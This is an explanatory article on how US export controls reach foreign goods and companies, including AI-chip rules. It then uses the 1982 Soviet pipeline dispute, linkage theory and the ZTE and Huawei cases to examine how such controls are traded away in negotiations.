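# Extraterritorial export controls and their use in trade negotiations

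## How US export controls reach goods and companies abroad

Export controls are laws that forbid people to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge out of a country without the government's permission. Governments have mostly used them to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from their rivals. United States controls go further than most because they also cover many products that have already left the country and some that were never in it. Lawyers call such controls extraterritorial. The most contested of these rules now concern the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make those chips.

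Since 2018, and especially since 2025, US administrations have delayed, suspended or loosened extraterritorial export controls in trade talks, mainly with China, which has created its own extraterritorial rules. Whether a government can use a control in trade negotiations and still have companies obey it depends on how the control works and why a company in Taiwan or Malaysia obeys it.

### Licences and the regulations behind them

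An export licence is a government permit for a particular seller to send particular goods to a particular buyer for a stated purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of export licences for most civilian goods and for "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military applications. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department handles most arms under separate rules. Besides dual-use items, the EAR cover purely civilian items and those military items that the State Department's rules leave out, according to the text of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

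BIS does not describe its job as security alone. The mission statement printed under Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, lists "national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives" together. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI since an executive order of 2026.)

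A company that wants a licence tells BIS what it is selling, to whom and for what use. Officials judge the application on its merits or start from a presumption of approval or denial, and they can attach conditions. For example, a rule on advanced chips published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. Some sales need no individual licence because they fall under a "licence exception", a standing permission with its own conditions.

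These controls apply only to items "subject to the EAR", meaning those over which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims control. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the code that defines the term, covers everything inside the United States, including goods in transit, and every item of US origin anywhere in the world. It also covers foreign-made products with enough controlled US content and certain foreign-made products of US technology. It excludes published information, patents and the results of fundamental research meant for publication.

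An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. The seller has to look it up on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive items, and then check the destination, the buyer and the use. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled "EAR99", and companies can send most of them to most countries without a licence.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined a re-export as a shipment of items subject to the EAR "from one foreign country to another". A German distributor that sells an American server to a customer in Turkey is re-exporting it, and has to get any licence the sale requires. The EAR also cover transfers within a single foreign country.

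### Control by item: US content and US technology

BIS can extend a rule abroad based on the item, the party that receives it, or the end use. Control by item is the oldest of these approaches and is fairly simple for products made in the United States, but foreign-made products require a further test.

The de minimis rule leaves a foreign-made product outside the EAR as long as controlled US parts, or software supplied with it, make up no more than a set share of its value. The limit is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a short list of embargoed ones, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Under Bureau of Industry and Security instructions, the company calculates the share by dividing the value of the controlled US content by the value of the whole product.

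A $1 million machine built in Germany might contain $200,000 of controlled US content, or 20 percent of its value. If the maker sells it to Brazil, that share is below the 25 percent threshold, so the de minimis rule does not make the machine subject to the EAR. The threshold for Iran is 10 percent, so the maker would have to follow US rules to sell the same machine there. The maker calculates the share itself and has to keep a record of the calculation.

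The $200,000 figure, and therefore the machine's percentage of controlled content, can change with the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* define controlled content as US items that would need a licence, or certain licence exceptions, to reach the final destination. A component that anyone may send to Brazil without a licence therefore doesn't count when the machine is going to Brazil, but may count when it is going to China. For certain sanctioned countries, even EAR99 parts count.

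Some items have no threshold. Several listed types of chipmaking tool are subject to the EAR if they are bound for China and contain even one controlled US-made chip, whatever the chip is worth, unless BIS has excluded them from the licence requirement. A legal note on Mondaq about the December 2024 rules explains that any US content above zero is enough. The exclusions cover tools shipped from a number of allied countries, including Germany. For certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, the zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exported the machine also controls it. BIS records that Japan added such equipment to its own control list in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

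A foreign direct product (FDP) rule can apply US export controls to a foreign-made item because of how it was made, even if it contains no US parts. The rule can cover an item made directly from specified US technology or software, or one made in a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself a product of such technology. Few if any advanced chip plants run without American machines or software, so the second condition covers a very large share of the world's advanced chips.

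The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limits each foreign direct product rule by destination, buyer or use. The Russia rule applies to goods bound for Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea, while the rule for advanced computing chips applies to shipments to any country. BIS developed the detailed tests largely during its campaigns against particular Chinese companies between 2018 and 2024.

### Control by party and by end use

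The Entity List, which BIS has kept since 1997, controls exports by party. It names companies, institutes and people, and sets the licence terms exporters must meet to send each one items subject to the EAR. The list began as a tool against nuclear proliferation, but the test for listing is now much wider. According to BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), officials need reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a party has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

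A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, with the Treasury where appropriate, generally makes these decisions. A majority can add a name, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote. Formally, one department can therefore block a removal that another has promised to a foreign government.

A listed company can get around a list of names by setting up a new company. BIS traditionally applied a listing to a company's branches but not to its legally separate subsidiaries. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to foreign companies owned 50 percent or more by listed parties, but it suspended that extension from 10 November, as it announced in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). For advanced AI chips, BIS also considers where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, whether or not either is listed.

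End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item. A part that is harmless in a bank's computer may need a licence if it will be used to build, maintain or repair a supercomputer in China. These rules usually depend on the seller's "knowledge" of the end use, and a seller who had good reason to know counts as knowing, even if they never asked.

Actual rules often combine the three. For example, some Entity List entries carry a footnote that triggers a special FDP rule. That rule makes a foreign-made component with no US content subject to the EAR because a particular company has ordered it.

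### An accelerator on its way to Malaysia

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations behind AI models. Suppose engineers in California design one, a foundry (a contract chipmaker) in Taiwan makes it, and a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese parent company buys it. Malaysia is a realistic destination. It became a top importer of AI chips, along with Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, while BIS was tightening controls on exports to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

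The designer first sends its files to Taiwan. Control by item applies on the ordinary ground that the files are US technology exported from the United States.

The chip that the foundry then makes is foreign-made and may contain no American parts, in which case its de minimis total is zero. The FDP rule for advanced computing still makes it subject to the EAR. The foundry must also consider who designed the chip. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were restricted data-centre chips unless the foundry could show otherwise. In November 2026, it reduced the ways of showing this when the designer or its parent company is based in certain countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips whose designer lacks "approved" or "authorized" status with BIS.

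Shipping the chip from Taiwan to Malaysia is a re-export. Until 19 November 2026, the destination alone did not trigger a licence requirement. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counted about 40 countries that did, and Malaysia was not among them. BIS added Malaysia and four other countries in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which means goods reaching a buyer or use that no licence covers. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the seller files reports, but this buyer has neither.

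The Chinese parent would have triggered a licence requirement even without that change. BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, that since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), wherever the company is. The Entity List is narrower while the 50 percent rule is suspended. The Malaysian subsidiary counts as a separate company, so a listing of its parent would not apply to it unless BIS had listed the subsidiary too.

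Finally, controls can depend on end use, for example if the data centre had a Malaysian parent but rented its computing power to Chinese firms. BIS once advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Since November 2026, BIS has required a licence above a set volume of computing power. This requirement can arise after delivery if the operator takes on new customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), it binds whoever holds the chips, including a holder who had no part in the original sale.

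This overlap can limit the effect of a concession in trade negotiations. If BIS dropped the licence requirement for Malaysia, this buyer would still need a licence because of where its parent is headquartered. But the headquarters test covers only advanced computing items. While the ownership rule is suspended, no similar test applies to other goods going to a listed company's subsidiaries, so a concession on that rule frees more trade than the accelerator example suggests.

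### The dispute in international law

International law recognises a few grounds on which a state may make rules. The simplest is territory, which lets a state govern what happens within its borders. Nationality lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. Some of the EAR's rules rest on this ground, such as the limits on what "U.S. persons" abroad may do to help weapons programmes. Under the protective principle, a state may also act against conduct abroad that threatens its security or basic functions. The usual examples are forging its currency and spying on it.

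The first two easily cover the Californian designer. They are harder to apply to the Taiwanese foundry's sale to a Malaysian buyer, because neither company is American and no part of the sale happens on US soil.

Critics of re-export controls argue that goods, unlike people, companies and ships, have no nationality. The European Community made this argument to Washington in 1982, in a dispute over equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. In their view, once a foreign company has bought a chip, the seller's government has no more claim on it than on any other foreign property. Otherwise, every country that supplied a part or a tool could claim a say over the finished product, and the claims would soon conflict. The EAR allow for such conflict by providing that compliance with the regulations does not release a company from its duties under foreign law.

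The United States defends this reach partly on the grounds of consent, because foreign companies that accept US technology know the terms and sometimes agree to them in writing. One of the older FDP rules covers products of US technology when the recipient of that technology must give a written assurance. The United States also invokes the protective principle, since advanced chips can be used for weapons design and military intelligence. A practical argument is that buyers could evade controls that ended at the first foreign port by using an intermediary abroad.

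The consent argument is strong for the company that signed but much weaker for one further down the chain, such as a foundry whose equipment came from a third country and was itself only a product of US technology. The protective argument is strongest for goods close to weapons and weakens as the rules spread to ordinary commercial computing. It also weakens when Washington offers to relax a control in return for tariffs or purchases, because other governments can then question how vital the control was. No international court has settled the matter.

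### Why foreign companies comply

Most foreign companies comply without being taken to court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach $300,000, an amount that rises with inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Exporters and re-exporters can be liable even if they did not know they were breaking the rules. US officials cannot simply arrest a manager in Taiwan or seize a server in Malaysia, but many of these companies have American subsidiaries, American bank accounts and staff who travel, all of which give the US ways to enforce its rules.

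For a technology company the larger threat is the loss of its suppliers. BIS can put the company on the Entity List or issue a denial order, which bars a person, American or foreign, from taking part in trade in items subject to the EAR. A chip foundry could then lose spare parts, software updates and new machines, and its customers might leave before its machines stopped. The November 2026 rule uses the same threat against data centres. Those already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". In the same rule BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements.

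Companies also check one another's compliance. BIS publishes a model certificate in which a supplier states that its product would fall under an FDP rule if it went to certain buyers or places, and the customer can rely on this certificate in its own checks. According to Holland & Knight, under the data-centre rule a seller is presumed to know that a licence is necessary if its customer will not supply enough information about the customer's own clients. A data centre that refuses to answer may therefore lose its supply of chips even if no US official acts.

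This pressure works best on companies with a lot of American business to lose. A trading firm newly set up to move one shipment of servers has no long-term supplier to lose, and its owners can set up another firm if BIS lists it.

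## The 1982 pipeline dispute and the theory of linkage

A company that does a lot of business in America has good reason to obey US export rules, but its own government may want it to do the opposite. Fruehauf-France faced this conflict in 1965, after the French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers and other truck equipment from it for export to China, then under a US embargo. Fruehauf-France was a French company, but Americans affiliated with the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of it, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. US officials began to investigate the sale, and the American parent told its subsidiary to cancel it. The French directors went to court, which put a temporary administrator in charge of the company so that it could fill the order. An appeal court in Paris upheld the appointment.

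The Fruehauf dispute concerned a single contract. A similar dispute in 1982 involved most of western Europe, and it ended when the United States withdrew its controls and reached an agreement with its allies on trade.

### Controls on equipment for a Soviet pipeline

In December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law and outlawed the independent trade union Solidarity. President Ronald Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible, and on 30 December his administration tightened US controls on exports of oil and gas equipment to that country. *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984), a legal study of the dispute, reports that Washington had controlled equipment for finding oil and gas since 1978. The new rules added equipment for moving gas. They targeted a pipeline from Siberia to western Europe, which Time's *A Deal in the Pipeline* priced at $10 billion. European companies had already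 signed contracts to supply it.

The December rules applied mainly to exports from the United States. The CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* reports that Commerce Department specialists thought them too narrow to block or delay the pipeline. The paper proposed barring foreign subsidiaries of US companies from selling the equipment, whatever its US content, and barring foreign products based on US technology. Reagan took both steps on 18 June 1982. He gave the objective as "to advance reconciliation in Poland" and said little had changed there (Reagan Library 1982).

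The regulations, which took effect on 22 June, included an early form of the foreign direct product rule. According to the European Community's *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), they covered foreign products derived directly from US technical data if the manufacturer had given a written assurance when it received the data, or had agreed in a contract to follow US export rules. They also covered these products if an American company received royalties for the data, no matter when the data had left the United States. A European factory that had licensed an American turbine design years earlier could therefore break US law by fulfilling a contract it had already signed.

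The Community argued that goods have no nationality. It also pointed out that Washington had issued the rules under its foreign policy powers rather than its national security powers. The United States had not claimed that its security was at stake, so it could hardly rely on the protective principle. The Community also objected that the rules disrupted contracts that were free of US restrictions when companies signed them. Washington had let companies complete existing contracts during the Iranian hostage crisis and the embargo on grain for the Soviet Union. This time it did not, and many subcontractors that used no American goods or technology might go out of business.

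The European Community also doubted that the measure would work. It argued that Soviet pipelines had enough spare capacity to cover the early deliveries even without Western equipment. In a second set of comments, *Gas Pipeline* (1982), it added that Siberian gas would supply less than 4 percent of its energy even at the maximum rate.

### Companies under two sets of orders

European governments told their companies to go ahead despite the US embargo. Britain used a blocking law, which forbids companies to obey another state's extraterritorial rules. Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, told Parliament that British companies had been ordered not to comply with the embargo (*British companies ordered to ignore US pipeline ban*, The Christian Science Monitor). West Germany and Italy were among the governments that had ordered their firms to proceed, according to a news report of 28 August in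 Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive.

The French government requisitioned compressors from Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas. The subsidiary had agreed to supply 21 gas compressors for the pipeline, using technology it had licensed from its parent in 1976. Shipping them would break the US rules, but its lawyers argued that its employees could face civil and criminal penalties in France if it refused. The company held back the shipment for three days while diplomats looked for a solution. On 26 August the Soviet freighter *Borodine* left for Riga with three compressors on board.

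Two hours later, Appleton writes, the Commerce Department asked for a denial order against Dresser France covering all US goods and technical data, and a hearing commissioner granted it the same day. Creusot-Loire, the French contractor buying the compressors, received a similar order. By 5 October the department had also obtained orders against one Italian, one Scottish and two West German companies over turbines with rotors that General Electric had made or licensed.

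Officials soon worried that the penalty was too strong. Before the Scottish company John Brown shipped its turbines, two members of Reagan's Cabinet wanted to bar it only from American oil and gas products. "The full denial order could destroy the firm, and the British are good allies," an official said in another report in Papers Past. On 7 September the department narrowed the order against Dresser France in the same way. John Brown's six turbines left Glasgow two days later. Being cut off from American suppliers was a serious threat, but Washington could not carry it out in full without ruining an ally's companies, and the threat did not stop the shipments.

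According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, to a French buyer for delivery to the Soviet Union. Sensor then refused to deliver because of the US embargo, and the buyer sued. On 17 September the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver.

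The court found that neither nationality, the protective principle nor the effects of the sale within the United States justified the American rule. As Appleton reports the judgment, it held that the protective principle allowed the United States to control an American company's foreign subsidiary only if US national security or creditworthiness was at stake. The ruling had no force in American courts, but in the Netherlands it meant that a US embargo did not excuse a breach of contract.

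When Dresser sued to stop the penalties, the US government argued that jurisdiction over a company depended on who controlled it in practice, not where it was registered. An executive in the parent group had the authority to tell Dresser France to obey either government and had chosen to disregard the US controls. Government lawyers also argued that the technology stayed American because a licence to use it does not transfer ownership, and that private companies could not limit the government's powers by contract. The judges refused to block the penalties but did not decide whether the United States had jurisdiction, and the case became moot when Washington withdrew the rules.

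### The November settlement

By autumn George Shultz, the new secretary of state, had negotiated a paper with the allies on economic relations with the Soviet bloc. Reagan's advisers discussed it on 9 November. According to the minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Meeting regarding the Allied Agreement on East-West Trade and Poland-related Sanctions* (1982), Shultz said that the allies' final approval depended on what Washington did about the sanctions. He did not want to announce that the sanctions were being lifted in exchange for an agreement, so he suggested that Reagan say he was acting "in the light of this agreement".

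Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, considered the paper little more than a promise to negotiate later. He proposed cancelling the penalties on European companies but only suspending the June rules, and removing the remaining sanctions once the allies had made firm commitments. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, wanted to drop everything at once. He said the sanctions were then at their most effective, and that companies and countries would find ways around them within a couple of years. He thought that keeping controls on American companies while their European competitors took the orders would give the United States no leverage over European governments.

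Reagan sided with Baldrige. In a radio address on 13 November (Reagan Library, 1982), he lifted both the December and the June measures and announced the understanding with the allies. They would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources of energy. They would also strengthen controls on strategic goods, monitor financial dealings with the Soviet Union and work towards common terms for export credit.

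The European companies could now complete their contracts, and the penalties ended. Their governments made few immediate concessions apart from the pause in new gas contracts. But Washington withdrew these rules without conceding that it had no right to make them, and the American negotiator refused the European governments' request to include a joint examination of extraterritoriality in the agreement.

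The United States gained a common programme that it had failed to get at two earlier summits, but most of it still had to be negotiated. Reagan cancelled the rules "on the expectation of firm allied commitments", which he hoped to have by the following May, according to the White House directive *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982). He wrote much the same to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. Reporters asked him whether he had "caved in", according to a transcript at the Reagan Library (1982). Reagan replied that he had wanted the agreement from the start and had turned to sanctions only when he could not get it.

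Appleton called the controls an "overwhelming failure", and they largely did fail to keep equipment from the Soviet Union. Shultz expected the Soviets to finish the pipeline and did not want the sanctions still in place when they did. The controls had more effect as pressure on the allies. Shultz and Weinberger disagreed about how to lift them but agreed that they had helped produce the common programme. Both men had reasons to defend the policy, but the allies' refusal to give final approval until they knew what would happen to the sanctions supports their claim.

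The stated purpose of the June rules was to change conditions in Poland. Five months later Washington withdrew them in connection with commitments from France, West Germany and other allies, so the rules had become a means of getting something other than change in Poland.

### Linkage as an exchange

Linkage means making a concession on one issue depend on a concession on another. "An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations" (1979), by Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett, explains why it can benefit both sides. An agreement on a single issue may help one country a great deal and hurt another. The winner could in principle compensate the loser with money, but governments can rarely pay each other openly for political concessions. A concession to the loser on a second issue can take the place of the payment.

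Suppose, hypothetically, that a US export control benefits Washington by 10 and harms Beijing by 15, while a Chinese control benefits Beijing by 4 and harms Washington by 12, measured in billions of dollars or any other common unit. Neither government would lift its own control without getting something in return, since Washington would lose 10 and Beijing would lose 4. If they lift both, Washington gives up 10 but avoids a harm of 12, for a net gain of 2. Beijing gives up 4 but avoids a harm of 15, for a net gain of 11.

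| Invented example | Position of the United States | Position of China |
|---|---|---|
| Only the US control exists | +10 | −15 |
| Both controls exist | −2 | −11 |
| Neither control exists | 0 | 0 |

The exchange takes both countries from the second row to the third. Both gain from it, but only because Beijing had already created a control it could trade away. Compared with the first row, before China had a control of its own, Washington ends up 10 worse off and Beijing 15 better off.

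This gives governments a reason to create controls that they do not otherwise want. If the Chinese control hurt China's own exporters, so that it left Beijing 4 worse off instead of 4 better off, Beijing could still gain overall by keeping it for a while and then trading it away. Washington had a similar reason in 1982. Its June rules penalised companies that had previously been free to trade, and it could then offer to remove the penalties.

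James Sebenius showed in "Negotiation Arithmetic" (1983) that adding an issue to a negotiation can also destroy a deal. In the invented example, Washington gains only 2. If Beijing insisted that Washington also lift a second control, worth 5 to the United States, Washington would lose 3 overall and refuse. Whether linkage helps therefore depends on which issues the negotiators combine, and removing one may make agreement possible.

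Real negotiators do not have these numbers. Cabinet members could not agree on what the pipeline sanctions were worth, although they had the same information. Security controls are especially hard to value because the benefit may be that a rival fails to build a weapon years later, whereas a tariff or a shortage of parts does immediate harm. The calculation also omits parties outside the negotiations, such as a Dutch or Taiwanese company that may lose a contract because of a control and gain nothing from its removal.

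### Threats and assurances

Linkage can also work through threats. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat has to come with an assurance that the threatened measure will not follow if the other side complies. Someone who expects punishment either way has no reason to give in. A government that uses an export control to get a concession must convince the other side that it will enforce the control and that it will lift it in exchange for the concession.

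Making a threat believable can conflict with assuring the target that it will be spared if it complies. In "Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances" (2021), Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argued that power makes a country's threats more believable and its assurances less so. A powerful country can easily carry out its threat, but it can just as easily accept a concession and then demand more. Reid Pauly called this the "assurance dilemma" in "Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't" (2024). Steps that make punishment look certain, such as giving officials broad discretion to impose it, can make it harder to promise that they will withhold it.

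Weinberger and Baldrige took opposite sides in this dilemma. If Washington had suspended the June rules instead of cancelling them, the allies would have known that the rules could return if the studies produced nothing, and would have had more reason to doubt that concessions would end the matter. Cancelling the rules gave the allies a much stronger assurance but left Washington with little beyond their promise to negotiate.

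A stay, which suspends a control until a fixed date, preserves the threat of reimposing it, so it appeals to two governments that distrust each other. Washington and Beijing exchanged suspensions of this kind in 2025. Each side can watch what the other does before the date arrives, but neither can be sure that the stay has done more than delay the controls.

Schelling's argument does not cover the foreign companies that have to obey extraterritorial controls and that also watch the negotiations. When Washington lifts a control, a foreign government may conclude that the United States keeps its promises, but a manufacturer may conclude that the next control will not last either and that it need not spend money preparing for it.

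In a second invented example, a manufacturer can pay 1 now to prepare for a new rule, for instance by tracing who owns its customers. If the rule applies and the firm is unprepared, it loses 10. If the firm thinks the rule has a probability *p* of applying, its expected loss from doing nothing is 10 × *p*. Preparing is worthwhile only if that loss is greater than 1, so *p* must be above 10 percent.

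Suppose a firm would lose 10 if a newly announced rule applied to it. If the firm thinks the rule is 60 percent likely to apply, its expected loss is 6, which is more than the cost of preparing, so it prepares. If the government then suspends the rule in a trade deal and the firm lowers its estimate to 5 percent, its expected loss falls to 0.5, and it saves money by waiting. If it still thought the rule 30 percent likely to return, it would go on preparing. A small change in the firm's estimate affects its decision only near the probability at which the expected loss equals the cost of preparing.

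The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. A chip foundry that would lose 100 because it relies on American machines should prepare even if it puts the risk at 2 percent. A small trading company with almost nothing to lose may never prepare. So a suspension should matter most to firms between these extremes. Firms may also wait if they expect enough notice to prepare before a rule returns.

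Firms' decisions about whether to prepare for a rule's return can also affect whether the government extends a suspension. If most firms are unprepared when a suspension is about to end, bringing the rule back will disrupt more trade and more companies will lobby against it, so officials may extend the suspension. Firms that expected an extension will then have been right, and fewer of them will prepare the next time.

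### Hubs and the search for substitutes

"Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how some countries can make much stronger threats than others because of their place in economic networks. Many of these networks, such as those that carry bank payments or internet traffic, run through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub, and the institutions to use that power, can collect information on the people who use the hub or cut them off. The paper calls these the "panopticon" and "chokepoint" effects.

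General Electric's turbine rotors were a modest chokepoint in 1982. European manufacturers had built their turbines around them, so Washington could put pressure on factories in Italy and Scotland through one American supplier. Officials disagreed about how long this would last, because a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the same kind of rotors. Weinberger told the National Security Council that Alsthom had shown no sign of replacing General Electric in four months and that most observers expected it to need at least two years. Baldrige replied that Alsthom would enter the market immediately if it saw General Electric shut out.

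Both could have been right, because a chokepoint may be very effective this year and still give customers a reason to pay for an alternative that will end it. A threat that Washington never carries out can have the same effect, since customers may start looking for another supplier as soon as they learn that supply is open to bargaining. The European Community had warned that the pipeline rules would cause lasting doubts about American companies as suppliers and as partners in licensing technology. Lifting the rules after five months did not necessarily remove those doubts.

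### Predictions for later bargains

The theory does not say whether governments should bargain with export controls. It does give several predictions about what should happen once they start.

- Trading away a control may invite retaliation against the next one. If a government wins relief by creating a control of its own, it should do so again, sooner and with less hesitation. Evidence for this would be a countermeasure aimed at a particular US control, followed by an offer to remove the two together. If the other government responded to the next US control with protests alone, as China often did before it had strong controls of its own, the prediction would look weak.
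- Trading away a control may weaken preparation by firms. Companies should spend less on checking customers and finding new suppliers once they think that a rule is unlikely to apply. The effect should be smaller where a stay has a firm end date or where a company could lose most of its business. Continued spending through a suspension would count against the prediction, unless other rules required the same checks anyway.
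- Lifting a control may show that the promise to lift is real. A government that keeps its side of a bargain should find it easier to get concessions in the next one. The evidence would be that the other side delivers what it agreed and accepts later promises with fewer guarantees. If Washington lifted one control and soon imposed another with a similar effect, the other side would have reason to discount its next promise.

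More than one of these can be true of the same bargain. Beijing might learn from a successful exchange both that Washington keeps its word and that a countermeasure is the way to make Washington negotiate. Firms that saw the exchange might stop preparing because they also believed the promise.

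## ZTE, Huawei and the rules on foreign-made chips, 2018 to 2024

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred ZTE, a Shenzhen maker of phones and network equipment, from trading in anything subject to the EAR. It lifted the ban in July, after China asked for relief during trade talks. A year later Huawei, a larger Chinese telecoms company, came up in the same talks. Both cases tested whether Washington could trade away a control on a single company. The Huawei case also led BIS to write a rule on foreign-made chips that it later adapted for AI.

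### ZTE's ban and its reversal

The ban grew out of an enforcement case in which ZTE admitted 380 violations of the EAR in March 2017. It had built telephone networks in Iran with US equipment, shipped equipment to North Korea and lied to investigators. The denial order in the Federal Register (2018) describes a team of ZTE employees whose job in early 2016 was to destroy records of the Iranian business. Each signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan, about $150,000. ZTE accepted civil and criminal penalties of $1.19 billion. BIS suspended $300 million of the penalties, and a seven-year denial order, on condition that ZTE told the truth and broke no more rules.

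ZTE had also told the government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, the company had not sent the letters of reprimand, and all but one of these employees had received a bonus for 2016. On 15 April BIS activated the denial order. It reasoned that paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, so paying another $300 million was unlikely to reform it. ZTE (2018) protested that it had spent over $50 million on export compliance in 2017 alone.

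ZTE depended on American chips and software. Within four weeks it announced that it was suspending its main operations, and Fortune (2018) reported that it faced possible collapse. In early May, at the first round of trade talks in Beijing, China asked the United States to ease the ban, according to the South China Morning Post.

On 13 May 2018, President Donald Trump wrote that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, explaining, "Too many jobs in China lost" (Trump 2018, *Tweets of May 13, 2018*). According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by WBUR (2018), the message surprised many of his advisers and came without prior discussion among the departments. The report also described talks on a deal covering both ZTE and tariffs on farm goods. Three days later Trump himself linked ZTE to trade, writing that nothing had happened with the company "except as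 it pertains to the larger trade deal" (quoted in Bredemeier 2018, *Trump*).

The new terms were harsher than those of 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018) raised the civil penalty from $661 million to $1.761 billion, of which ZTE had already paid $361 million. ZTE had to pay another $1 billion and deposit $400 million in an American bank, and it would lose the deposit if it broke the terms within ten years. It also had to replace its boards of directors, dismiss its senior leadership and pay for a compliance coordinator chosen by the bureau. The bureau's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), dated 13 July, lifted the ban but kept a ten-year denial order in reserve.

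The settlement is reasonably defensible as law enforcement. A bankrupt ZTE would have paid nothing more, and the coordinator let BIS monitor the company, which a ban would not have done. But BIS had concluded in April that a further fine would probably not work. Eight weeks later, after the president had told it to find a solution, it settled for a larger fine and closer supervision. The deal is harder to defend as a trade concession, because by 20 July the talks had broken down and the United States had imposed tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched* (2018).

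### The attempt in Congress to restore the ban

Senators from both parties tried to undo the deal with an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have restored the ban on sales to ZTE and stopped federal agencies from buying ZTE or Huawei equipment. WHYY's *Senators move to reverse Trump's deal lifting sanctions on China's ZTE* reported that the amendment passed the Senate in June despite lobbying by Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary. The House bill limited only government purchases, and in July negotiators from the two chambers dropped the sales ban.

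Congressional sources gave several explanations for why Congress did not restore the ban on ZTE. Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018) reported that the Congressional Budget Office had counted the loss of ZTE's fine, about $1.3 billion, as a cost of restoring the ban, which lawmakers would have had to make up elsewhere. A source told the magazine that Democrats were happy to use this estimate as an excuse. The White House had also lobbied heavily.

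Senator Marco Rubio said that Congress had traded away the ZTE penalties to the administration in return for a stronger review of foreign investment. He and five colleagues had asked the negotiators for both, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton.

The episode showed Beijing that the United States could halt the operations of a company with some 75,000 employees in less than a month, and that a request at the highest level could reverse the decision almost as quickly. The shutdown gave Beijing a reason to develop Chinese chips, and the reversal gave it a reason to raise export controls in the next trade talks. American suppliers had lost a large customer and regained it within three months. The law-firm alert *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018) warned that the company still faced hostility in Congress, so its suppliers could not treat the matter as closed. Congress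 had found that a control is difficult to restore once it has been traded away, especially when the government has collected money for lifting it.

### Huawei: a listing with repeated reprieves

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List on 16 May 2019, days after trade talks stalled and Washington raised tariffs. Sellers needed a licence to send Huawei any item subject to the EAR, including ordinary EAR99 goods, as Covington's *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019) explained.

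A listing did not cover separate subsidiaries, so officials also had to name 68 Huawei affiliates in 26 places, from Belgium to Vietnam. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that Huawei would otherwise probably use them to evade the restrictions. In August it listed 46 more affiliates. Each round covered only companies that BIS had already found, not any that Huawei might set up later.

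A few days after the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) softened it with a temporary general licence that let companies keep existing Huawei networks and phones working. Some rural American telephone companies relied on this equipment. The bureau issued the licence for 90 days and extended it five times, for about 45 to 90 days each time, before letting it expire in August 2020.

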